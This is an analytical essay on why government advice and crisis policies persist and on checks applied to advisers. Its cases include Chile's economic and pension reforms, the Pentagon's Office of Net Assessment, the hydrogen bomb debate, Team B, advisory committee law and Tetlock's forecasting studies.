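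Sweden's government lacked the legal power to close many businesses. It did not start work on a temporary Pandemic Act until August 2020, and the Act came into force the following January. The Commission thought the legal basis should have been ready by March 2020.

Both countries had dropped almost all their restrictions by the spring of 2022. Britain's changes to its advisory system lasted longer. GO-Science now has internal guidance to publish SAGE's papers and minutes from the start of an emergency. In March 2026 the UK government broadly accepted the Inquiry's recommendations, which include an open register of experts and routine publication of economic and social advice as well as scientific advice. The 1984 law that ministers used to order people to stay at home remains in force.

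## Why does advice given in a crisis stay in force after the crisis ends?

Britain's pandemic orders have ended, but the law that authorized them is still in force. So whether a crisis policy has lasted depends on whether one looks at the orders, the legal powers behind them, the offices that carried them out, or the habits officials picked up. Offices are the easiest to count, so much of the statistical evidence is about them.

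### How long do government agencies live?

In a 1976 book on whether government organisations are immortal, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 that existed inside US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reported what looks like the opposite result. Of 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59 per cent, as in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

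Much of the gap comes from how each chose his sample. Kaufman compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1946. He also left out independent agencies, which may have fewer protectors than those inside a cabinet department. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, but he counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions changed, even when its staff kept doing some of the same work. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied closures in Britain, also separate the end of an agency from the end of its policy. Neither Kaufman's figure nor Lewis's shows how long policies last, and Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies.

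Lewis's results are more useful on why agencies end. In any given year, an agency that Congress had created by law was about half as likely to close as one the executive had set up on its own. The risk of closure was about two-thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was founded. It was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, added that agencies insulated from presidential control tend to last longer. Performance may matter less than one would hope. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close, but ministers were more willing to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

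### Does government shrink back after a crisis?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in each crisis and shrinks only partway back afterwards. Emergency laws remain in force, courts approve new powers, and people get used to them.

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation partly supports this claim. President Hoover set it up in 1932 to lend to troubled banks, modelling it on a lending agency from the First World War. According to Lewis, a scandal over its loans in 1950 and 1951 divided the parties, with Democrats wanting to reorganise it and Republicans wanting to abolish it. The Republicans won the presidency and Congress in 1952, and a 1953 law wound it up and created the Small Business Administration, which still backs loans to small firms.

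Another example is the system under which American employers deduct income tax from wages, which Milton Friedman helped design as a young Treasury economist during the Second World War. The government needed the money quickly, but it kept the system after the war because it was a very convenient way to collect taxes. Friedman later regretted helping to create a system that funded a government he thought far too large.

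Spending figures support Higgs less clearly. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, but fell below 12 per cent by 1948. Its later growth, during the Korean War and the Cold War, may have been a response to new threats. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger public sector, relative to its economy, than the United States.

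Higgs thought spending was a poor measure of government power, because a regulation can add a great deal of power and cost the government almost nothing. This is reasonable, but it makes his ratchet claim hard to test. The federal government dropped nearly all its wartime price controls by 1947, yet a few New York apartments still have rent controls descended from the federal rules of 1943. Those apartments are evidence of a ratchet if the test is whether any powers survived, but there is very little sign of one if the test is how many controls ended. Some measures may survive because the people who benefit, like these tenants, have a strong reason to defend them and few other voters care as much.

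### Why early choices are hard to reverse

The political scientist Paul Pierson offered a more general explanation in a 2000 article on "increasing returns", meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. He illustrated it with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

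After the first draw, the share of red balls is either two-thirds or one-third. The hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point, because the urn already holds 101 balls. The share therefore settles down, and the early draws have the most effect on where it settles, but nobody can predict the result at the start because every final share of red is equally likely. If policy works like this, an adviser whom a government listens to while it is setting up new institutions can have much more effect than an equally persuasive one who arrives ten years later.

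Pierson took his list of causes from the economist Brian Arthur. A new system is expensive to set up, people learn to use it, they gain by using what others use, and they plan expecting it to continue. Pierson thought politics was especially prone to this pattern because the winners can rewrite the rules in their own favour, and because a bad policy, unlike many bad products, seldom faces a competitor that could replace it.

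The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. A policy that has lasted because it works well looks much like one that has lasted because it is too hard to change. Telling them apart requires a case where the policy's opponents came to power and tried to change it.

### How Chile's economists reached the junta

Chile comes close to such a case. Between 1957 and 1970, about a hundred Chileans studied economics at the University of Chicago, many of them under an agreement with the Catholic University in Santiago that the US government helped fund. Some of these "Chicago Boys" wrote a free-market programme for the conservative candidate in the 1970 presidential election, but he lost to the socialist Salvador Allende.

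In 1972, as Chile's economy deteriorated under Salvador Allende, a former naval officer named Roberto Kelly asked a group of economists for a plan that the navy could use. Their long document, later known as *El Ladrillo* ("the brick"), proposed freeing prices, opening the country to trade and selling state companies. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and senior officers had copies of the plan the next day. Frank Church's US Senate committee reported that people working with the CIA had helped to prepare an economic plan that the junta used.

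The economists now had access, but they did not yet control policy. The navy took charge of economic affairs within the junta, Kelly ran the planning office, and Sergio de Castro, one of the plan's main writers, advised the economy minister. For about eighteen months, the government freed prices but cut spending and inflation only gradually.

Then the price of copper, Chile's main export, more than halved, while inflation was still above 300 per cent a year. In March 1975 Friedman visited Chile, met the dictator, Augusto Pinochet, for about 45 minutes and recommended drastic cuts in spending. In April Pinochet gave his finance minister, Jorge Cauas, exceptional powers to make such cuts and appointed de Castro minister of the economy. The economy shrank by about 13 per cent that year. Inflation did not fall below 10 per cent until 1981.

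The evidence that advice shaped policy is stronger here than for Cherwell's bombing minute. Pinochet had no economic programme of his own, some ministers advised him to go slowly, and his government's later measures followed much of a document written before the coup. Tariffs fell from an average of more than 90 per cent to a nearly uniform 10 per cent by 1979. Brazil's generals were expanding state companies in the same years, so military rule alone does not explain the policy. The 1975 cuts are weaker evidence, since the fall in copper revenue would have forced almost any government to spend less. Pinochet kept the copper company Codelco under state ownership because the armed forces were legally entitled to a tenth of its export sales.

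The dictatorship had removed the usual checks on advisers. It closed Congress, banned or suspended the political parties, suppressed the unions and censored the press. Its agents killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. The economists did not have to persuade a legislature or face voters who had lost their jobs. In August 1976 Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, argued in the American magazine *The Nation* that the regime could not have carried out its economic programme without the repression. Chilean agents killed him with a car bomb in Washington the next month, although his wider campaign against the regime was enough of a motive without the article. Inside the junta, the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, opposed parts of the programme until Pinochet removed him in 1978.

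### The crash of 1982 and the return of democracy

In 1979 de Castro fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring inflation down. Wages kept rising with past inflation, so Chilean goods became too expensive. Meanwhile, lightly regulated banks borrowed abroad and lent heavily to companies controlled by the banks' owners. De Castro lost his post in April 1982, and the government devalued the peso in June. The economy shrank by more than a tenth that year. In January 1983 the state took over several banks, including the two largest private ones. By then almost a third of workers were unemployed or on emergency work schemes.

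Pinochet responded by turning to other advisers, who raised tariffs to 35 per cent by late 1984. In 1985 he appointed Hernán Büchi, who had trained at Columbia University and worked on the earlier reforms. Büchi cut tariffs again and resumed selling state companies, but he did not bring back the fixed exchange rate, and a new law tightened bank supervision. The broad programme survived partly because the government dropped the parts that had failed worst, and also because Pinochet could not lose an election over the crash.

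Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, and the opposition took office in March 1990. Chile's new finance minister, Alejandro Foxley, had led a research institute that spent years criticising the Chicago economists. His government raised taxes to pay for social programmes, strengthened workers' rights and taxed short-term foreign capital by making investors deposit part of it without interest. But it also cut tariffs from 15 to 11 per cent, though the constitution did not require it. Exports were growing quickly, and Foxley and his colleagues wanted to show that a democratic government could manage the economy. They seem to have kept the policy, at least on trade, because they had come to think it worked.

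### Why private pensions were harder to change

Pensions were different because many of the new leaders disliked the system they inherited. José Piñera, a Harvard-trained economist and Pinochet's labour minister, had designed it, and the junta made it law in November 1980. Each worker pays 10 per cent of wages into an individual account. A private company called an AFP invests the money for a fee, and at retirement the worker draws it down or buys an income for life. New employees had to join from 1983, but the armed forces and police kept their own state-funded pensions.

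Moving to private pension accounts is expensive. Workers' contributions used to pay for current pensioners, so when those contributions go into private accounts, the state has to find other money for the pensions it still owes. Pierson, in his work on welfare cuts under Reagan and Thatcher, saw this double payment as a major obstacle to privatising a mature pension system. In Chile, the cost was several per cent of national income a year in the 1980s. The government met it largely by holding down other spending, and did not have to ask voters.

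Several things then protected the system:

- A worker's savings stood in an account with the worker's name on it, so any plan to pool the money looked like confiscation.
- The AFPs earned fees from nearly every formal employee and lobbied to keep them. By 2019 they managed savings worth about four-fifths of Chile's annual output, much of it lent to Chilean banks, companies and the state.
- Under the 1980 constitution, only the president could propose laws on social security, and they needed a majority of all members in both houses. Until 2006 there were also appointed senators. Until the electoral law changed in 2015, a coalition with just over a third of the votes could win one of a district's two seats.
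- The planning office had sent young officials to study in Chicago, and they and their students later worked in ministries, universities and the AFPs themselves. Most of the centre-left's own economists also had American doctorates and were wary of undoing a funded system.

Private accounts and an industry that manages them are not always enough to keep a pension system in place. Argentina and Hungary introduced compulsory private accounts in the 1990s, and both governments took over most of the money between 2008 and 2011, when they were short of funds and controlled their parliaments. Their systems were younger than Chile's and still had a large state pension beside them. The comparison suggests that constitutional hurdles and an evenly divided Congress were much of the reason Chile's system lasted.

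Those hurdles had been quite good at stopping politicians from redirecting the savings, but they could not stop savers from spending them. During the pandemic, Chile's Congress got around the president's monopoly on pension bills by passing a temporary constitutional amendment that let people withdraw a tenth of their savings. Two more withdrawals followed, and people took out about $50 billion in total.

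By then many Chileans were angry about low pensions, especially people who had spent years in informal work or caring for relatives. Governments had already added tax-funded pensions for the poorest in 2008 and for most people over 65 in 2022. President Gabriel Boric took office in 2022 promising to end the AFPs, but he lacked a majority in Congress, which passed a compromise reform in January 2025.

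| | Before the 2025 reform | After the 2025 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's contribution | 10% of wages | 10% of wages |
| Employer's contribution | About 1.5%, for disability and survivors' insurance | 8.5%, reached in steps over about nine years |
| Where the extra 7% goes | – | 4.5% to the worker's account, 1.5% as a loan to a public fund that repays it with interest, 1% to compensate women for lower pensions |
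| Who manages the accounts | AFPs | AFPs, with a tenth of existing members put out to tender every two years |

The reform requires employers to contribute to pensions again and adds some shared insurance. It also sends more money into the individual accounts, so the AFPs may manage larger funds than if Boric had never tried to abolish them.

### Andrew Marshall's forty-one years

Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who had worked with the Gaither panel in 1957 and later for Kissinger, became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973. The office compared American military strength with that of rivals and looked for long-term trends. According to an essay published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, it came out of an agreement between Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then secretary of defence and formerly Marshall's colleague at RAND. Marshall never had anything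 like de Castro's power over a national economy, but he stayed in the post until January 2015, serving under eight presidents and twelve defence secretaries.

*Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a biography of Marshall before 1973, attributes this longevity partly to his understanding of how organisations behave. Marshall avoided publicity, and many people in the Pentagon first saw his face in a 1994 article. His office ran no weapons programme and did not draft the budget, so the services had less reason to fight him than they had to fight McNamara's analysts. He also let secretaries ignore him. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) reports that the office's influence varied with each secretary's priorities and relationship with the director. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall.

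Marshall's other resource was the people he trained, who called themselves graduates of "St. Andrew's Prep". *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012), the earlier version of the biography, traces two of them. Barry Watts, an Air Force officer, served in the office twice and then moved to a think tank. Andrew May wrote a doctoral thesis on RAND, joined the office, and taught a university course on net assessment with Watts. When Marshall retired, May ran the office until a permanent successor arrived. Marshall's former staff were also useful allies. In 1997 the secretary of defence, William Cohen, planned to move the office out of the Pentagon but gave up after they and Marshall's friends protested.

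It is harder to say what the reports from Marshall's office changed. Andrew Krepinevich, who worked for Marshall and wrote the essay on the office's history, cites its part in the debate over the B-1 bomber. The argument was that a new bomber would force the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences, leaving it less money for offensive weapons. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and President Reagan revived it in 1981, but Reagan had campaigned for a stronger military and might have revived it anyway. In the 1990s the office spread the idea that precision weapons and computers were causing a "revolution in military affairs", and a Chinese general later said that his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote. Most of the praise comes from Marshall's associates and most of the reports are secret, so outsiders can trace the spread of the phrase much more easily than any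 decision that depended on it.

On 13 March 2025 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed. His memo gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild it in line with Hegseth's priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). Civilian staff moved to other jobs. In the Senate, Charles Grassley, a Republican who had long criticised the office's contracts, had argued for closing it, while the Democrat Jack Reed objected to the closure (The Independent).

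That October, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget. A Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials, updated in June, still records both the office and the director's post as disestablished and names no director after March 2025. The list mainly covers high-ranking officials, so it may omit whoever now runs the smaller office. Either way, the office appears to have lost the direct access to the secretary that Marshall had for most of his career.

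Hegseth could do this by memo because the law did not require him to keep the director's post. He had less freedom when he reorganised the Pentagon's technology offices. Breaking Defense notes that Congress requires by law that one of them report to the secretary and another to the deputy secretary. Both reporting lines began as personal arrangements of Ash Carter, a former secretary who championed the two offices. Carter died in 2022, but the reporting lines stay in force unless Congress changes them.

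### Five routes to persistence

Advice can outlast the adviser through law, staff, procedure, vocabulary and beneficiaries. Each route has failed somewhere.

| Route | Why it preserves advice | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Opponents must win a vote to undo it | Reporting lines of two Pentagon technology offices | Chile's pension withdrawals |
| Staff | People the adviser trained stay on or return | Economists in Chile's ministries | Net Assessment's staff in March 2025 |
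| Procedure | Officials need last year's paperwork to do this year's | PPBS in the Pentagon | PPBS in civilian departments |
| Vocabulary | Successors go on asking the same questions | RAND's "second-strike force" | The same term supported opposite policies |
| Beneficiaries | People who would lose from a change resist it | Chile's savers and pension companies | Argentina's and Hungary's private accounts |

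Beneficiaries seem to be the strongest of the five when they can also use the law, as Chile's pension companies could. Prussia's landlords could also defend their interests, but the Song farmers who borrowed from the state could not.

Advisers' vocabulary spreads furthest but has the least control over policy. Staff can adapt advice to new circumstances, which a law cannot do, but a new minister can abolish their posts. Law and procedure can preserve a decision after the reasons for it have gone, as happened with America's wartime tax deductions.

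## Which checks on advisers have been tried, and how well did they work?

Governments can find it very hard to undo advice they have adopted, so mistakes are best caught before the decision. Impeachments in England and congressional hearings on McNamara mostly came too late to do this. Governments have also tried earlier checks, such as hiring a second adviser, organising dissent, opening advice to the public and, occasionally, counting how often an adviser was right. When these checks fail or annoy a leader, the leader can still dismiss the adviser.

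### Advisers with opposite biases

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's game to a ruler who hears two biased advisers in turn, both of whom know the right figure. She always gains by hearing both if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, she does no better than if she had asked only the less biased one.

Suppose the true figure is x, a general wants 0.05 more, and a treasurer wants 0.05 less. If the ruler hears only the general, the ruler's average loss is about 0.016. But she could follow the general's figure unless the treasurer names one at least 0.10 lower, and then follow the treasurer's. If the general tells the truth, the treasurer gains nothing by objecting, because a figure 0.10 too low is as far from what he wants as the truth is. If the general exaggerates even slightly, the treasurer does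 better by objecting, and the general gets less than he would have by telling the truth, so he tells the truth.

This fails if x is below 0.10, because the treasurer cannot name a figure 0.10 lower. In those cases the general can say only that x is low, and the ruler chooses 0.05. Her average loss is then less than 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 if she let the general decide.

Krishna and Morgan proved that two advisers who each speak once can never reveal everything they know, but that advisers with opposite biases may reveal it all if they can also answer each other. The result assumes that the ruler knows both biases and that the advisers don't make a deal. It also concerns bias rather than ignorance, and two advisers with the same bias can still correct each other's mistakes when each knows only part of the truth.

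### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to consider whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". The Commission, the civilian agency that built nuclear weapons, told President Truman that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more (memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

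The General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside scientists and engineers, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but the bomb's power had no upper limit, and they expected its use to kill enormous numbers of civilians. Six members said the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing methods would probably detect a test if anyone cheated.

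Truman therefore had competing advice, but his advisers did not have equal access to each other's arguments. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a paper that mainly criticised the scientists' position. The Chiefs saw no need for a crash programme but opposed renouncing the bomb. According to *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, Commission chairman David Lilienthal asked permission to show the paper to Oppenheimer's committee. The White House replied that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President", so the scientists could not respond to it.

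On 31 January Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence took a recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted about ten minutes. Lilienthal, who still had doubts, began to explain that the country relied too heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Truman interrupted to say that a quiet examination would have been possible if a senator had not discussed the bomb in public, but now he had no choice. According to Oxford University Press's blog, Truman had made up his mind before the meeting. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons".

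The committee's opposition did lead to three months of debate. Lilienthal told the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that if the Commission had supported the bomb in November, nobody would have considered the fundamental issues. But by late January, Congress and the press were demanding a decision so strongly that Acheson thought further delay impossible.

The scientists' technical forecast was good. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, although the device used a design that nobody had thought of in 1949. The majority were less accurate about the Soviet Union. They thought it might well not produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it tested one comparable to the American device in 1955.

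Herbert York, a physicist who ran a rival weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right, because America's atomic bombs would have protected the country even if it had waited. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may be right, since restraint could have failed to stop the Soviet programme and still done the United States very little harm.

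In 1954 the US government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and that probably discouraged other scientists from giving unwelcome advice.

### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence work, proposed a rival to the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The board had some reason for concern, because the official estimate in 1966 had predicted 800 to 1,200 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, and the actual number was about 1,600.

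William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) describes the experiment as a concession to the right of President Ford's party, which was mounting a strong challenge to him that year.

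Two of the three rival teams studied technical questions. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the third, which studied Soviet aims and became famous as Team B. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes its mandate as determining whether the data the official analysts used could support a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the analysts thought. The board was therefore asking for one side of an argument, and it chose people who believed that side.

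In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff compared Team B's claims with later evidence. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines without sound, and it treated this absence as ominous. It denied that economic trouble would limit Soviet forces in the foreseeable future, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

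Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He was not a neutral judge, since he had once written such estimates and had helped negotiate the arms control agreements that the panel's supporters disliked. But the bomber count and the missile tests do not depend on his opinions. Pipes went on defending his team's reading of Soviet doctrine, which is harder to check than the number of bombers.

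Team B probably had little direct effect on later estimates, according to Garthoff. The official analysts did overestimate Soviet missile accuracy in the late 1970s, but mainly because Soviet tests went better than expected. The panel had more influence outside the government, because someone quickly leaked its conclusions to the press.

Team B had the opposite bias to the official drafters, so by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning it might have helped. But Ford already had advisers who shared Team B's bias. The heads of intelligence in the armed services had formally dissented from the official estimate for years, and the Air Force's view was about as alarming as Team B's. Team B and the official drafters also never fully debated their differences.

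### Organised dissent

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents manage disagreement deliberately instead of leaving it to whichever departments were strongest. The president should make sure that someone argues for each serious option, help advocates who lack staff or information, and watch for signs that the process is going wrong.

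George listed nine such signs. One is that advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, as the Joint Chiefs learned to do with McNamara. Another is that only a plan's supporters have examined its main assumptions, as with the Army's proposal for missile defence. A third is that the president depends on a single channel of information, as Nixon came close to doing.

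George wanted an aide to run this system as a neutral "custodian" who would not promote his own policies. Critics asked whether a neutral aide would have enough power to make cabinet members cooperate. Kissinger had that power, but he was not neutral and advocated more strongly than any other adviser.

George's evidence was a set of cases. In one, President Eisenhower decided in 1954 not to send American forces to rescue the French in Indochina, after hearing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argue for intervention and the head of the Army argue against it. But Britain had refused to join an intervention and congressional leaders would not support one without allies, so Eisenhower might have stayed out anyway. George also counted the Cuban missile crisis as a success, and in his *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler* he said there were others.

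If none of a leader's advisers opposes a proposal, the leader can appoint someone to argue against it. The Catholic Church appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. In experiments, a devil's advocate criticises a proposal without having to offer another. A related method, dialectical inquiry, also requires a counterproposal.

Experiments on these methods mostly favour having a critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested middle managers rather than students. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but members of the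 consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Nearly all the messages they saw from the others came from a script. The participants all favoured a low award of less than $150,000. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high award because he believed in it. In others, he made the same arguments, but the participants knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then wrote down more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the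 devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons why they had been right.

The second experiment, published in 2001, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned argument and that another disagreed, but they did not know what the third believed. The arguments were again identical. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem. The advocate known to believe the argument did no better than the other two.

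These results do not contradict Schwenk's, since he mostly compared a devil's advocate with no critic at all. Nemeth also measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether a group chose correctly. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry and found that most of the experiments used students and left out leadership. This is a serious gap, because an official who contradicts a president may lose a career, and students in an experiment face no such risk.

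George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, was something like Nemeth's third devil's advocate during the Vietnam War. He sincerely opposed sending more troops in 1965, but President Johnson called him the "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard of his views would not think the government was divided. Ball later complained that historians had taken the label literally. Johnson sent the troops, and he could tell himself that he had heard the other side.

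More disagreement does not always improve a team's performance. When De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams, they found that teams that argued more about the task tended to perform worse, with a correlation of about −0.23. A larger 2012 review by Frank de Wit and colleagues found an average correlation close to zero, with better results among top managers and in teams whose disputes did not become personal. Failing teams also tend to argue more, so part of the negative correlation may come from poor performance causing disputes. In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, written three decades after George's first article, he and Eric Stern still thought a devil's advocate was of some help, despite serious difficulties in making the role work.

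### Open meetings and balanced committees

In 1972 Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, partly because members suspected that industry was writing policy through committees the public had never heard of. The Act covers most groups that include people from outside the government and collectively advise the president or a federal agency. Each committee must have a charter, announce its meetings in advance, keep minutes, and normally let the public attend. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. A federal official must call or approve each meeting, and most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

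The Act is easy to avoid. It does not cover a group made up entirely of officials, or outsiders who each give their own advice. An agency can also hire a contractor instead, or have a subcommittee develop the advice and send it to the full committee for approval. Agencies can close meetings that deal with secrets or personal information. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy, and critics argued that industry executives had in effect been members. A federal appeals court decided in 2005 that the Act did not apply, because only officials had a vote or a veto.

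These exceptions would have covered most of the influential American advisers of the Cold War. RAND worked under contract, and McNamara's analysts and the members of Kissinger's crisis committee were officials.

The Act also does not protect a committee from the government it advises. In January 2025, after President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including a board that was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of two scientific panels. In February, Trump ordered several committees closed and told his staff to find more to close. The Commerce Department shut down committees that advised on economic statistics and the census.

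Officials kept other committees but removed their members. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and chose replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccination policy. Kennedy had a reason to keep the committee, because federal law requires most health insurers to pay for vaccines it recommends. In December the new members voted to stop recommending that every baby be vaccinated against hepatitis B at birth. In January 2026, without a committee vote, the government reduced the number of vaccines it recommended for all children.

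Medical associations did use the Act to challenge Kennedy's new appointments in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the appointments while the case continued, finding that Kennedy had probably violated the Act. The requirement for balance, which courts had often found too vague to enforce, therefore had some effect. The challenge was easier because Kennedy had replaced everyone at once and publicly explained why. A government that replaced a few members each year would be much harder to challenge.

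It is difficult to know whether open meetings improve advice, because no government has run similar committees in public and in private and compared the results. Open meetings let outsiders find errors and conflicts of interest, but they may also lead members to hold their frank discussions elsewhere.

### Keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to measure how well experts predict. From the mid-1980s he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's deficit growing, shrinking or staying about the same. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

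The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time. Specialists predicted events in their own field little better than well-informed people from other fields did. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions, while those who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did best.

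The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate and more overconfident than the others. Tetlock attributed this to editors and audiences preferring bold, simple stories, which are also the most likely to be wrong. A government that chooses advisers by reputation may therefore do worse than one that chooses qualified people at random, although Tetlock did not test this.

Scoring can also reward honesty. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser believes that a coup has a 70 per cent chance. If he says 70, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If he says 90 to sound more impressive, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Exaggerating worsens his expected score, but he may still do it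 if he cares more about changing the policy.

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency paid for tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, found that the most accurate 2 per cent or so of forecasters in one year mostly stayed well above average in the next, so their accuracy reflected skill as well as luck. Governments can also score their own staff. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and reported in 2014 that in about 94 per cent of them, the analysts had rated the actual outcome as more likely than not. Many of those questions were probably easier than Tetlock's, but the analysts were, if anything, too cautious.

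Few governments regularly check their advisers' forecasts against what happened. One obstacle is vague language, because an adviser who never gives a number can claim afterwards to have been right. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

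Much advice also can't be scored because it concerns something the government then prevents. For example, nobody will find out whether Imperial College's estimate of British deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic was accurate. Wars and pandemics are too rare for any adviser to build a record on them. Leaders may not want a record anyway, since it would also show when they ignored an adviser who was right.

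### Abolishing the adviser

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of outside scientists, the President's Science Advisory Committee, into the White House. Its members did not work for the armed services or their suppliers, and Eisenhower used their technical advice to question some of the weapons the services wanted.

President Nixon found the committee less useful. In 1970 one of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Garwin had led a review of the aircraft for the White House the year before, and the administration was keeping the review secret. Congress stopped paying for the airliner in March 1971, and the review came out that August after a lawsuit. Other scientists who had advised the government criticised Nixon's missile defence system. In January 1973,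 soon after his re-election, Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office that supported it.

Nixon's complaint was fair, since a president can hardly speak freely to advisers who may soon campaign against him. But Garwin's testimony had given Congress information that the White House was withholding, and after 1973 the president had no comparable group of outsiders to question the Pentagon's technical claims. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, and President George H. W. Bush created a new outside committee in 1990.

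Congress set up its own adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its staff usually set out options without recommending one. In 1984 the office published a paper by Ashton Carter, a young physicist who later became secretary of defence, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office asked outside experts to review it and kept it in print.

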